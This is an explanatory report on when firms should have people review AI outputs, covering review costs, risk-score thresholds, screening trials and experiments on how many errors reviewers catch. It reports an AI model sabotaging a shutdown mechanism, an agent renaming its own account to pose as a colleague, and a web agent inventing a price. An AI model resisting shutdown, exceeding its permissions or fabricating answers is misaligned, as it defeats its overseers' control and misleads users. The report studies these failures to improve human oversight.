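Reviewing a case before the AI acts also delays every step that depends on that action. Kovrr gives the example of a four-minute review in an automated workflow that would otherwise finish in nine seconds, which makes the workflow take about 28 times as long. A firm should add the cost of this delay to c. In the example with 10,000 cases, one dollar of delay per case would add $10,000 to the cost of reviewing everything.

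### Errors that repeat, and error rates nobody knows

If errors are unrelated, catching one saves L but doesn't help the firm find others. AI errors often share a cause, such as one misread rule. Suppose all 200 errors in the example come from the same misreading, and the firm holds back the batch while it checks 200 cases at random. If reviewers catch 70% of the errors they see, the firm has a 94% chance of catching at least one. If it then finds and fixes the cause, it avoids the full $40,000 loss for $1,200 of review. This fails if the misreading looks right to every reviewer, because they will then miss it in every case.

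Errors can also spread to people who never used the AI system. *AI-Augmented Research* (2026) models a literature in which some papers take their answer from the same AI and the rest come from careful researchers working independently. If the careful researchers are right 80% of the time and more than 37.5% of papers rely on the AI, then by the paper's formula the majority view is wrong whenever the AI is wrong. A firm that counts each bad answer as a separate loss will miss this effect.

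Even for ordinary errors, a firm may not know p. But the rule requires only p × q, which the firm can estimate by reviewing a sample and measuring the share of cases in which someone correctly catches an error. In the example, full review is worth its cost if that share is above 6/200, or 3%. If reviewers catch three errors in a sample of 200 cases, the estimate is 1.5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.3% to 4.3%, so full review could still be worth its cost. If they catch 14 in a sample of 1,000, which would cost $6,000 to review, the interval is 0.8% to 2.3%. That is entirely below 3%, so the firm can conclude that full review isn't worth its cost.

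The firm needs to know q separately if it wants to work out how many errors get past review. Kovrr recommends measuring q by slipping known errors into the queue and counting how many the reviewers catch.

Any of these estimates can go out of date when the vendor updates the model or the firm gets a different kind of customer. SPC for Excel similarly warns that even when Deming's rule favours no inspection, a factory still has to test enough parts to know that the supplier's error rate is stable.

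### Limiting what a wrong action can do

A firm can limit the harm from wrong actions instead of looking for them. It can cap the size of a payment, give the system a copy of the data to work on, or delay an action long enough for someone to cancel it. Kovrr recommends spending money on these measures when review costs more than the losses it prevents.

Suppose the 10,000 cases are refunds, and a cap reduces the loss per error from $200 to $50. The expected loss falls from $40,000 to $10,000. If the cap costs $5,000 to set up and sends 500 legitimate larger refunds to a person at $6 each, the firm is still $22,000 better off, even if nobody notices the errors. The cap also makes review less worthwhile, because review would now prevent only $0.70 of loss per case.

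A cap on each action does little to limit the damage from a repeated error. If the system wrongly paid out $50 in each of 10,000 cases, the firm would lose $500,000, so the firm also needs a limit on the daily total. Caps don't work for some tasks, such as giving medical advice, because a single wrong sentence can do serious harm and a clinic has no use for a system that can't give medical advice.

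### When other people bear the loss

So far, L has included only the firm's own loss, but errors often harm others too. Suppose each escaped error in the example costs the firm $200 and its customers another $400, because they miss payments and owe penalty charges elsewhere. Reviewing everything still costs $60,000, and it saves the firm $28,000 and customers $56,000. Review therefore produces a net gain of $24,000 overall, but the firm loses $32,000. If the firm had to compensate customers for at least 58% of their losses, its own loss per error would rise above $429 and it would choose to review.

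Skipping a check can impose costs even when the output is right. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) notes that every reader who wants to rely on a scientific paper has to verify it again. If a firm saves $6 by sending out an unchecked report and four recipients each spend $6 checking it, the recipients spend $24 in total.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build a theory of the whole economy around this problem. It depends on two costs:

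cost to automate = difficulty of the task / (computing power × available knowledge)

cost to verify = expert's wage × time until the outcome is known / expert's experience

The cost to automate falls quickly as computing power grows, but the cost to verify changes slowly because people need time to gain experience and some outcomes take a long time to appear. A programmer finds out within milliseconds whether code compiles, while an investor in a start-up may wait years for a result. Catalini and colleagues include this wait in the cost to verify because whoever approves the work remains responsible for it. Their measure is therefore broader than c. They also expect automation to remove the junior jobs in which future experts learn, which would make verification more expensive.

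The two costs divide work into four zones:

| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is cheaper than a person** | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| **A person is cheaper than AI** | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

Firms have a reason to use AI in the Runaway Risk Zone because they collect the savings at once, while much of the harm comes later or falls on others. In the model, a firm chooses how much to spend on verification by minimising

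verification spending + ℓ × m × u × A

A is the amount of work the AI does, u is the share of it that nobody verifies, m is how far the AI's behaviour departs from what people want, and ℓ is how much the firm has to pay for the resulting harm. If ℓ is zero, the firm leaves the harm out of its calculation and spends as little on verification as it can. This can happen without anyone in the firm being careless or mistaken. The firm in the example with $400 of outside harm is in the same position, since it pays for only a third of the damage.

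Catalini and colleagues therefore want governments to make firms pay for more of the harm, through liability rules, compulsory insurance or financial guarantees. Insurers would first need incident reports and records of what AI systems did, and private insurers may be unable to cover the largest risks. Catalini and colleagues also recommend that the system fall back on a cautious default where people can't verify the work, which is another way to limit what a wrong action can do. Catalini, a researcher at MIT Sloan, argues in an article by the business school that competition makes it unrealistic to restrict AI to assisting people.

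The paper mostly presents a model. Its equations for the two costs are assumptions, its plotted paths are illustrations, and it leaves a full formal treatment of its later sections, including the one on over-deployment, to a future version. Its evidence comes from other researchers and includes a fall in demand for entry-level workers in jobs exposed to AI, and laboratory tests in which AI agents worked around their instructions. In one set of tests, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when researchers told it to allow the shutdown. These results suggest that unverified work can go wrong in serious ways, but they don't measure what verification costs or how fast that cost is changing.

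In the model, the gap between the two costs widens largely because computing power can grow without limit, while verification depends on human experience. AI can also make checking cheaper, as it did for the people who reviewed requests for default judgments. The paper allows for AI checkers but assumes they share many of the blind spots of the systems they check, without estimating how many.

*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes a case in which automatic checking worked well. Its author, a specialist in mathematical proofs about software and hardware, had AI produce proofs and designs and used a proof-checking program to verify the mathematics. He found the checking took little enough effort that the work was more productive overall, though he doesn't claim that others would get the same result. A program can't check a business strategy in this way.

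Specifying the work may also turn out to be a bigger limit than verifying it. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), also theoretical, argues that people would still have to specify what they want even if software could check every output perfectly. For new kinds of work, human effort would still grow in proportion to the size of the task.

Published criticism of Catalini and colleagues has been mild. Farsight's *The Slopconomy and its Alternatives*, an interview with Catalini, calls the paper part economic model and part "civilisational warning" and jokes that it isn't simple. The newsletter Import AI (2026) was more favourable and stressed that societies can choose whether to prepare for AI. Economists don't seem to have published a formal reply yet.

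One weakness is that the Runaway Risk Zone includes work that nobody needs to check. The paper defines work as too expensive to verify when checking costs more than anyone would pay for safety. In the original example, with no harm to outsiders, checking a case costs $6 and prevents $2.80 of loss, so the work belongs in that zone. But 98% of the outputs are right, and skipping the review is best for everyone. The model counts only verifiable AI work as productive, so it gives those 9,800 correct outputs no value. Telling harmless unverified work from the dangerous kind requires knowing how large the losses are and who bears them, and the four zones don't show either.

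## Choosing which cases people review

In the example with 10,000 cases, reviewing every case cost $32,000 more than it saved. But that calculation uses an average error rate, and some cases are usually much more likely to be wrong than others. If a firm can tell which ones, it can review only those.

### Scores and thresholds

Selective review usually starts with a score that estimates how likely each output is to be wrong. The score may come from the AI system, a separate model, or simple facts about the case, such as a missing receipt. The firm sets a threshold, sends cases that score above it to people, and lets the other outputs take effect. People also check a random sample of the cases below the threshold.

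Suppose the riskiest 1,000 of the 10,000 cases contain 120 errors, a rate of 12%. Reviewing them costs $6,000. Reviewers catch 84 of the errors, which avoids $16,800 of loss, so the firm gains $10,800. The other 9,000 cases contain 80 errors, a rate of 0.9%. Reviewing them too would cost another $54,000 and avoid only $11,200 of loss.

A firm that uses the average error rate of the reviewed group to decide how many cases to review can easily review too many. By the break-even rule, a case is worth its $6 review if its chance of being wrong is above 4.3%. Suppose the next 500 cases in order of risk have an error rate of 3%. With them added, the reviewed group would still average 9%, well above the threshold, but the extra reviews would cost $3,000 and avoid only $2,100 in error costs.

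### Chow's rule

In *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), C. K. Chow worked out this threshold for machines that classify patterns, such as printed characters, and can reject a doubtful one. The machine calculates a probability for each possible answer. If those probabilities are correct, the cheapest policy is to accept the most probable answer when its probability is at least 1 − t, and to reject the case otherwise, where

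t = (cost of a rejection − cost of a correct answer) / (cost of an error − cost of a correct answer)

If a correct answer costs nothing, a rejection leads to a $6 review and an error costs $200, then t is 3%, so the machine's answer stands if it is at least 97% likely to be right. Chow's rule gives every rejection the same cost, so it doesn't allow for reviewers who make mistakes. If reviewers catch only 70% of errors, t rises to 4.3%, the same figure as in the break-even rule.

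The formula also shows how moving the threshold changes the number of errors reviewers find. A case exactly at a 3% threshold has a 3% chance of being wrong, so reviewing 100 more cases like it would expose about three errors. Chow used this relation to calculate a machine's error rate from the share of cases it rejects at each threshold, without checking any answers, but the calculation fails if the probabilities are wrong.

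### Would a person do better?

A case that is hard for the AI may be just as hard for a person. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel proposed a method called learning to defer in *Predict Responsibly* (2018), which takes the person's likely performance into account. Past cases show where the AI and the person each tend to go wrong, and the system passes a new case to the person only if

AI's chance of error − person's chance of error > c/L

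Suppose the AI has a 10% chance of being wrong about each of two refund claims, and having an employee review a claim costs $6. The first claim depends on a policy clause that staff know well, so she would get it wrong 2% of the time, and her review would avoid $16 of expected loss. The second depends on a receipt that nobody can read properly, so she would get it wrong 9% of the time, and her review would avoid only $2. Under Chow's rule, she would review both claims.

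*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) notes that dividing cases between people and an AI works better than leaving them all to one or the other only if each is better at some of the cases. If the AI is better at every kind of case, accuracy is highest when people review none. The cases a person handles better than the AI can also differ from one person to the next, so *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams* (2023) includes a version that matches cases to individual team members.

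CoDoC, a medical system from Google DeepMind, applies this idea to scans. It uses past cases to estimate whether the AI's reading or a clinician's is more likely to be right. Google DeepMind's *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* reports 25% fewer false positives on one set of mammograms, and simulations in which clinicians had to read two-thirds fewer cases. All the data were historical, so no clinician worked with the system or reacted to it.

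Learning to defer is also limited because either the AI or the person decides each case alone. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) illustrates this with an artificial task that has four possible answers. The AI sees one clue and the person sees another, and each clue only narrows the answer down. Even a perfect rule for choosing between the AI and the person would fail when both were wrong, but someone with both clues would always know the answer.

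### When there are too few reviewers

The rules so far apply when the firm can review every case worth reviewing. If it can't, it has to rank them. Alves, Leitão and colleagues have adapted learning to defer for several experts who can each take a limited number of cases, and Lykouris and Weng (2025) have adapted it for congested review queues.

When reviews take different amounts of time, the firm should rank cases by the loss avoided per minute of review, which can put a less risky case ahead of a riskier one. In the example, reviewing a case with a 12% chance of error avoids an average loss of $16.80, or $1.68 a minute if the review takes ten minutes. Reviewing a case with a 6% chance of error avoids an average of $8.40, but that is $4.20 a minute if the review takes two minutes. A reviewer could check five of these quicker cases in ten minutes and avoid an average total loss of $42.

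A firm that reviews a fixed number of cases a month knows how many reviewers it needs, but in a bad month it leaves out cases worth reviewing. If it instead reviews every case above a fixed threshold, it includes all of those cases, but the workload varies from month to month.

### Checking the cases that looked safe

If people review only the high-scoring cases, the firm learns nothing about the rest. It cannot tell whether their error rate is zero or 10% until customers start to complain. It also cannot infer the overall error rate from the cases it reviews. In the example, reviewers find errors in 8.4% of the cases they open, but they would find them in only 1.4% if they opened everything. GAO had the same problem with the Pentagon's vouchers, because nobody could say how the review team had picked the ones it examined.

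Checking a random sample of the low-scoring cases solves this. Suppose reviewers check 300 of the 9,000, for $1,800. They find about two errors, which avoids less than $400 of loss, so most of the money pays for information about how many errors remain. Each sampled case represents 30, so reviewers would find about 60 errors if they checked all 9,000. Adding the 84 found in the riskiest tenth gives 144, and dividing by the 70% detection rate gives an estimate of 206 errors, close to the true 200.

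An estimate based on two errors is very rough, but the sample would show a large change. If a model update raised the error rate in the low-scoring group to 6%, reviewers would find about 13 errors in the 300 cases, and nine are enough to suggest that the whole group is worth reviewing.

A firm can also let the results decide how much it checks. Harold Dodge, an engineer at Bell Laboratories, published a plan of this kind for production lines in 1943. Inspectors start by checking every item. Once they have passed a set number in a row, k, they check only a random share, s. As soon as they find a defect, they go back to checking everything. If defects occur independently at a rate p and inspectors catch them all, the share of items they check in the long run is

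s / [s + (1 − s)(1 − p)ᵏ]

The table applies this to AI outputs, with k at 50 and s at 10%. Reviewers who miss errors also go back to full review less often, so the last column replaces p with the rate at which they find errors.

| Error rate | Share reviewed if reviewers catch every error | Share reviewed if they catch 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 12% | 12% |
| 2% | 23% | 18% |
| 10% | 96% | 81% |

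The plan suits AI errors that share a cause, because once reviewers catch one error, they review every later case while somebody looks for the cause. But the plan can reduce review too early. At an error rate of 1%, the next 50 cases have a 61% chance of containing no errors. Dodge designed the plan to limit the share of defects that leave the factory, and a firm that wants the lowest total cost would set k and s differently for cheap and expensive mistakes.

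### Rules by amount, action and reversibility

Many organisations use simple rules instead of scores. Ramp's customers can send larger expenses to a manager, and American agencies may have a ceiling above which officials examine every voucher. Unlike risk scores, which are based on how likely an error is, these rules are based on how much an error would cost.

Choosing cases by amount can work about as well as using a risk score. Suppose every case in the example has the same 2% chance of being wrong, but an error costs $2,100 in 500 large cases and $100 in the other 9,500. The average error still costs $200. Reviewing only the large cases costs $3,000 and avoids $14,700 in losses, a gain of $11,700. Using the risk score gained $10,800 and required twice as many reviews. A firm that knows both the chance of an error and its cost should multiply the two. In this example, a large case with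 a 1% chance of error is worth reviewing, but a small one with an 8% chance isn't.

For AI agents, the type of action often matters more than the amount. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It opened the user administration page and renamed its own account "Alex Turner". Then it sent its question to somebody else and waited 81 turns for a reply. Only two of its 98 actions, renaming the account and sending the message, changed anything outside the agent. A rule requiring approval for changes to user accounts would have stopped the renaming with a single review.

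Reversibility is a good basis for a review rule because an agent's work is often hard to undo. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs and judged that resetting the agent to its state before the error would have been enough in only 35. In most of the others, the fault was in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again. Resetting an agent also doesn't reverse its actions in other systems, so the agent may repeat a payment that has already gone through.

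The agent shouldn't enforce such rules itself. In Luo and Leon-Garcia's design, developers write the permitted actions and the points that need human approval into the application's specification. Separate software checks each interaction against the specification, so the agent can't skip a checkpoint by misjudging its own action.

Rules have gaps too. A customer who knows the amount limit can split a claim to stay under it. A list of risky actions covers only what its author thought of, and few people would have listed renaming one's own account as a way to contact a colleague.

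People who work with agents also change which actions they review. In Anthropic's data on Claude Code, users let the agent run without approvals more often as they gained experience, replacing a rule with their own judgement about when to step in. That may be reasonable when they are watching and can undo the agent's work, but switching off approvals lets the agent delete files without permission as well as read them. The increase may also be partly due to people who stopped using the agent after poor early results.

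### Breast screening with one reader or two

The best evidence on selective review comes from medicine. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to either this standard screening or AI-supported screening. The AI system scored each examination from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, one radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The system also marked suspicious areas on the images.

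*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer...* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the workload and the cancers found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the final results. Interval cancers are cancers that screening did not find and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years.

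| | AI-supported | Two readers |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women called back for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that radiologists using AI did 44% fewer readings and found more cancers. There were also 12% fewer interval cancers, but that difference could be due to chance. The trial was designed to show that the interval cancer rate with AI was no more than 20% higher than with two readers. The confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial narrowly met that aim.

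The trial can't show how much of the benefit came from selection. Removing a second reader doesn't help find more cancers, so the extra detections probably came from the scores and marks the radiologists saw. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) points out that the trial didn't measure breast cancer deaths or overdiagnosis (detecting cancers that would never have caused harm).

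A radiologist still read every examination in MASAI, so it supports reviewing low-risk cases less, but not leaving them unreviewed. Earlier studies show that the choice of threshold matters. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer imaging* describes one in which AI screened out the lowest-risk examinations before any radiologist saw them. At a low threshold, this cut the workload by 17% and excluded 1% of the examinations with cancer. In another study, a single radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 7. This cut the workload by about a third without missing any cancer that two readers had found.

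Reading fewer mammograms doesn't necessarily free much of a radiologist's week. Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026), in *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI in screen-reading mammograms?*, estimated that reading screening mammograms takes up only 9% of radiologists' work at Norwegian breast centres. Replacing one of the two readers with AI would save half of that. They assumed that a reading takes one minute and that assessing a woman who is called back takes an hour. If AI raised the share of women called back from 3.2% to 5.5%, the extra assessments would take more time than the AI saved on reading.

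Based on those times, the 48,444 fewer readings in MASAI would save about 807 hours and the 83 additional call-backs would take 83 hours, which still leaves a net saving of about 724 hours. This estimate leaves out any change in the time radiologists spend discussing doubtful images.

### Fact-checking with and without people

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, tested which cases an AI should decide alone and what information people should see about the rest. They paid members of the public, with a bonus for accuracy, to judge whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. GPT-4o, which had no internet access in this test, estimated the probability that each statement was true.

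The method needs one measurement, V(x), which is the share of statements people judge correctly when they see that the AI puts the probability of truth at x. If the AI decided alone, it would be right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. The AI should therefore decide the statements where V(x) is lower than this probability, and people should decide the rest.

In the first stage, in July 2024, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each. When the AI gave a probability of 50%, no better than a coin toss, people were right 62% of the time. When it gave a probability below 33% or above 69%, they were less accurate than the AI. In the second stage, that September, new participants tried several ways of dividing the work. Their time is averaged over all statements, including those the AI decided.

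| Who decides | Correct | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides everything | 73.3% | None |
| People decide everything without seeing the AI's probability | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| AI decides when confident; people decide the rest without seeing its probability | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| AI decides when confident; people decide the rest and see its probability | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

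Letting the AI decide the cases it was confident about raised accuracy and cut human time by more than half. Showing people the AI's probability on the remaining cases barely helped, because those probabilities carried little information.

People did badly on the confident cases mainly because they trusted themselves too much. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. They also put in less effort, spending about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it certainly true than when the AI rated it 50% likely to be true. The abstract of an earlier study of radiologists, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023), similarly recommends giving cases either to a radiologist or to the AI, and rarely to both, unless radiologists can learn to use the AI's information better.

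In the fact-checking experiment, reduced effort lowered the quality of people's judgements only slightly. But the participants earned a bonus for each correct answer, which most reviewers don't, so effort could fall further elsewhere. Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn't Necessarily the Best AI* (2020) describes a theory by the economist Susan Athey and colleagues in which a firm may do better to leave people in charge, even if the AI makes better decisions, because people pay more attention when they have authority.

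Agarwal and colleagues also calculated what would change with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026. With internet access, it was right on 86.4% of a sample of 5,000 statements. The share of cases that should go to people fell from 45.5% with GPT-4o to 13.9%, and the gain over letting the AI decide everything fell from 2.3 percentage points to 0.4. Both falls are predictions based on how people behaved in 2024, and no one tested them with new participants. Some of Sol's apparent errors also came from the answer key. The researchers checked 20 of these errors and found that the official answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12.

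The calculation maximises accuracy and ignores the cost of human time. At $6 a review, each additional correct answer would cost about $120 with GPT-4o, the older model, and about $210 with Sol. If an error cost $200, having people review this many cases would save money with GPT-4o but lose slightly with Sol. The firm could still have people review only Sol's most doubtful cases, where they help most.

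A model's accuracy is a poor guide to how much review it needs. Sol was right 80.4% of the time without internet access and 86.4% with it, but the share of cases sent to people was about 14% either way. GPT-4o was right 67.5% of the time when the researchers asked it to state a probability, and 73.3% when they calculated one from its internal word probabilities. Yet asking for a probability sent fewer cases to people, 33% against 45.5%. The share sent for review depends on how many cases fall in the range where people do better than the model, which overall accuracy doesn't measure.

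### Where selection fails

All of these methods depend on the score, and AI systems often report too much confidence. Suppose 1,000 cases in the example have scores that imply a 2% chance of error, but 10% of them are wrong. The scores put them below the 4.3% threshold, so nobody reviews them, and the firm loses $20,000. Reviewing them would have cost $6,000 and prevented $14,000 of that loss.

A firm can correct this if the score puts cases in the right order. Agarwal and colleagues sorted statements into 200 groups by GPT-4o's raw score and replaced each score with the share of statements in its group that were true. This method, called calibration, needs cases with known answers. It can't repair a score that fails to separate good outputs from bad ones. When researchers tested CoDoC on chest X-rays for tuberculosis, it improved results for three of five commercial AI systems. For the other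 two, no rule based on the systems' confidence would have helped significantly. A second AI won't necessarily give a better score either. *Toward Human AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* warns that it may share blind spots with the first.

A score that worked last year may also fail when the cases change. Sánchez cites a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that hospitals were already using when researchers tested it on outside data. Given one patient with sepsis and one without, it scored the patient with sepsis higher only 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams* includes a version designed to handle differences between past and new cases, but a firm still has to notice when the cases have changed, and the random sample is the most direct way to do that.

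Even a good score leaves errors among the cases that looked safe. In the example, the riskiest tenth of cases had six times the average error rate, but 40% of all errors were in the other nine-tenths. Relying on an agent's own warnings may miss more. Wang and colleagues found that only 31% of the failed runs they studied contained a warning from any source, although 72% contained evidence against the error before the failure. A firm that reviewed only flagged runs would therefore have missed more than two-thirds of these failures. An AI model labelled the runs, and the sample includes only failures, so it can't be used to measure how often agents raise false alarms.

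A low AI score can also make the remaining reader less accurate. Sánchez reports that in experiments, people read mammograms much less accurately when the AI had missed a cancer. If a mammogram gets only one reader because of its low score, and that reader also relies on the score, an AI mistake both removes the second reader and makes the first more likely to miss the cancer.

Random samples don't protect against rare disasters either. If one of the 9,000 low-scoring cases would cause an enormous loss, a random sample of 300 has a one-in-thirty chance of including it. For actions that could do that much damage, a firm is better off with a rule that sends every case to a person, whatever its score.

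## What reviewers cost and how many errors they catch

Sending a case to a person helps only if that person notices what is wrong with it. The earlier examples assumed that reviewers catch 70% of errors. In recent experiments with AI agents, people caught between 28% and 65% of the wrong outputs that had no obvious sign of failure, and they often felt sure that the ones they missed were correct.

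### Who reviews, and what the work involves

The reviewer is often the worker who gave the AI the task. She knows what she asked for, but she also wants to finish. A dedicated reviewer, such as a member of the Pentagon's voucher team, checks other people's cases and has to work out the background each time. A senior person who signs off may spend only a few minutes on a case, relying on the earlier checks, but takes responsibility for the result.

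In July and August 2025, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers who use AI agents to write software (*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, 2026). Twelve of the developers worked for Microsoft, as did the researchers. Reviewing finished code was only part of how the developers oversaw their agents. Before handing over a task, they wrote standing instructions and listed things the agent must never do, such as deleting certain files. Many then planned the work with the agent and split it into pieces small enough to test separately. They could also watch the agent as it worked, but most of them rarely did.

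The developers planned carefully partly to save themselves review later. How closely they reviewed depended on what the code was for. One read and approved every line of production code, because colleagues make decisions that depend on that developer knowing exactly how it works. Another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype, which can be risky if the prototype ends up in use. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real sessions with coding agents, found that code changes left largely to the agent introduced security weaknesses at about 3.8 times the rate of changes people wrote alone. The ratio doesn't measure the effect of skipping review, because a scanning program detected the weaknesses and people may delegate different kinds of code from those they write themselves.

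Developers also took shortcuts. Some judged the agent's work by the quality of its plan, assuming the agent had followed it, and some treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct.

### The price of one review

The cost of a review is what the reviewer costs the employer per hour, including overheads, multiplied by the time the review takes. At invented rates, a reviewer at $36 an hour who takes ten minutes costs $6 a case. A developer at $90 an hour who takes 20 minutes costs $30, and five minutes of a senior engineer's time at $180 an hour adds $15. Expertise can make a review several times more expensive even when nobody spends long on a case.

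How long a review takes depends on who wrote the work. Developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that they read their own code much faster than an agent's. One spent a long time working out how to change a font size. Developers also felt they had to reread everything whenever the agent fixed a problem, because the fix might have changed something else. If the developer in the example sends back a quarter of the versions she reads, she reads each piece of work 1.33 times on average, and the price rises from $30 to $40.

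Paid hours also include meetings, breaks and waiting. If a reviewer spends six hours of an eight-hour day reviewing, a review that takes $6 of their time costs the employer $8.

Two AI systems with similar accuracy can need different amounts of review. Wang and colleagues cite a test of two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of the first system's cases and 29.6% of the second's. At $6 a review, the first system would cost $5,760 more to review over 10,000 cases.

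### Checking an agent that browses the web

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. The participants checked the work of Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser and lists its steps alongside screenshots.

In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks and could step in at any point. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts at that task ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and made one up. Only three participants noticed, and none of them got the right answer.

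The second study tested three ways of summarising the agent's work. A flowchart showed its steps, a text summary linked each claim to a screenshot, and a checklist showed which requirements the answer met and what the agent had assumed. People caught the fewest wrong answers with the flowchart and the most with the checklist, but each design was tested on different tasks, which may explain some of the difference.

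For the third study, the researchers built the checklist into a new display and compared it with the original one. Each participant judged four answers with each display, two right and two wrong. Overall accuracy rose from 72.9% to 77.1%, and the average time per answer fell from 233 to 221 seconds. But the published averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, and that accuracy rose only because they wrongly rejected two right answers with the original display and none with the new one. When people missed an error, they were more confident with the new display (4.8 on a seven-point scale) than with the original (3.6).

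### Checking a coding agent

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, ran a larger experiment with 36 people who knew basic Python programming. Each used a coding agent on six short tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, contained an error that failed an automatic check in two, and contained a silent error that passed the check in the other two. The researchers had told participants that the check covered only basic functions.

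Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent errors with a recorded result. Their confidence rating was 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 of the 43 missed errors that had a valid rating.

| Study | What people checked | Wrong outputs caught |
|---|---|---|
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, second study | Web answers, flowchart | 39% |
| | Web answers, text summary | 52% |
| | Web answers, checklist | 65% |
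| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, third study | Web answers, original display | 54% |
| | Web answers, new display | 54% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Code, first three tasks | 28% |
| | Code, last three tasks | 51% |

In 65 of the 71 cases, people did more than the compulsory check, but in 23 of these they only did something general, such as rerunning the example they had been given or asking the agent to check its own code. In 40 cases they tested something the task depended on, and in 35 of those the result exposed the error. In five cases they had evidence of the error but didn't notice it.

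In one task, the agent's code was meant to add up a customer's charges, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Testing a charge with an equal refund would reveal the error, because the balance should be zero, but testing a cancelled charge would not. The reviewer had to think of the refund test, run it and notice that the answer was wrong.

Python beginners fixed 17% of the silent errors, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the error and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. Some of the extra five minutes went on the repair, so the difference doesn't measure how much longer a good check takes.

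Both sets of experiments had far higher error rates than most reviewers see. Half the web answers in the third study were wrong, and two-thirds of the coding tasks contained an error. After seeing their first results, at least one participant suspected a trap and checked more carefully. People who see one error in a thousand cases may do worse, but professionals reviewing cases they know may do better than the volunteers did on short, unfamiliar tasks.

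In the report's running example, reviewers catch 70% of errors, and full review breaks even when each error causes a loss of $429. If they caught 39%, the break-even loss would rise to $769 per error.

A second reviewer or a senior sign-off catches some of the errors the first reviewer missed, but fewer than one might expect. In the coding experiment, people fixed the silent error in the easiest task 75% of the time and in the hardest 8% of the time. Suppose half of a firm's errors are as easy to fix as the first and half are as hard as the second. One reviewer would catch about 42% of them. Two working independently would catch 94% of the easy errors but only 15% of the hard ones, or 55% overall, and most of the additional errors caught would be easy ones. If all errors were equally hard to spot and one reviewer still caught 42%, two would catch 66%.

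### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion even when it is wrong. Mitchell and colleagues connect it with complacency, in which people watch a system less closely because it usually works. They also cite studies in which people took fluent writing or citations as signs that an answer was accurate.

Participants in the web experiments reasoned in much the same way. When they accepted a wrong answer in the second study, they often said the agent's steps looked sensible. The flowchart, which showed the steps most prominently, had the lowest detection rate. An agent with a sensible plan can still carry out a step badly, as it did when it invented the aquarium price.

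The coding experiment gives some evidence of complacency. People fixed 12 of 24 silent errors that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from just six people, so it is weak evidence that vigilance fades so quickly.

Some of what looks like bias may be a sensible use of time. One participant in the coding experiment said the tasks felt unimportant and they would check more if the stakes were high. Better displays or training might help if people miss errors because of misplaced trust, but if they decide that checking isn't worth the trouble, the employer has to change what they get for doing it. Both causes probably matter. People caught no more errors with the new display in the web experiment, and extra pay alone might not have helped in the five coding cases where people overlooked evidence they had produced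 themselves.

### The contracting paradox

Paying people to check is harder than it sounds, because an employer usually can't see whether a reviewer read a case carefully or just clicked "approve". Suppose the firm pays a bonus, B, whenever the final output is correct. If the reviewer approves without looking, the output is correct with probability 1 − p. If she checks, she catches a share q of the errors, and the probability rises to 1 − p + pq. Checking therefore raises her chance of the bonus by p × q. If the effort costs her e, she will check only if

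B × p × q ≥ e, or B ≥ e / (p × q)

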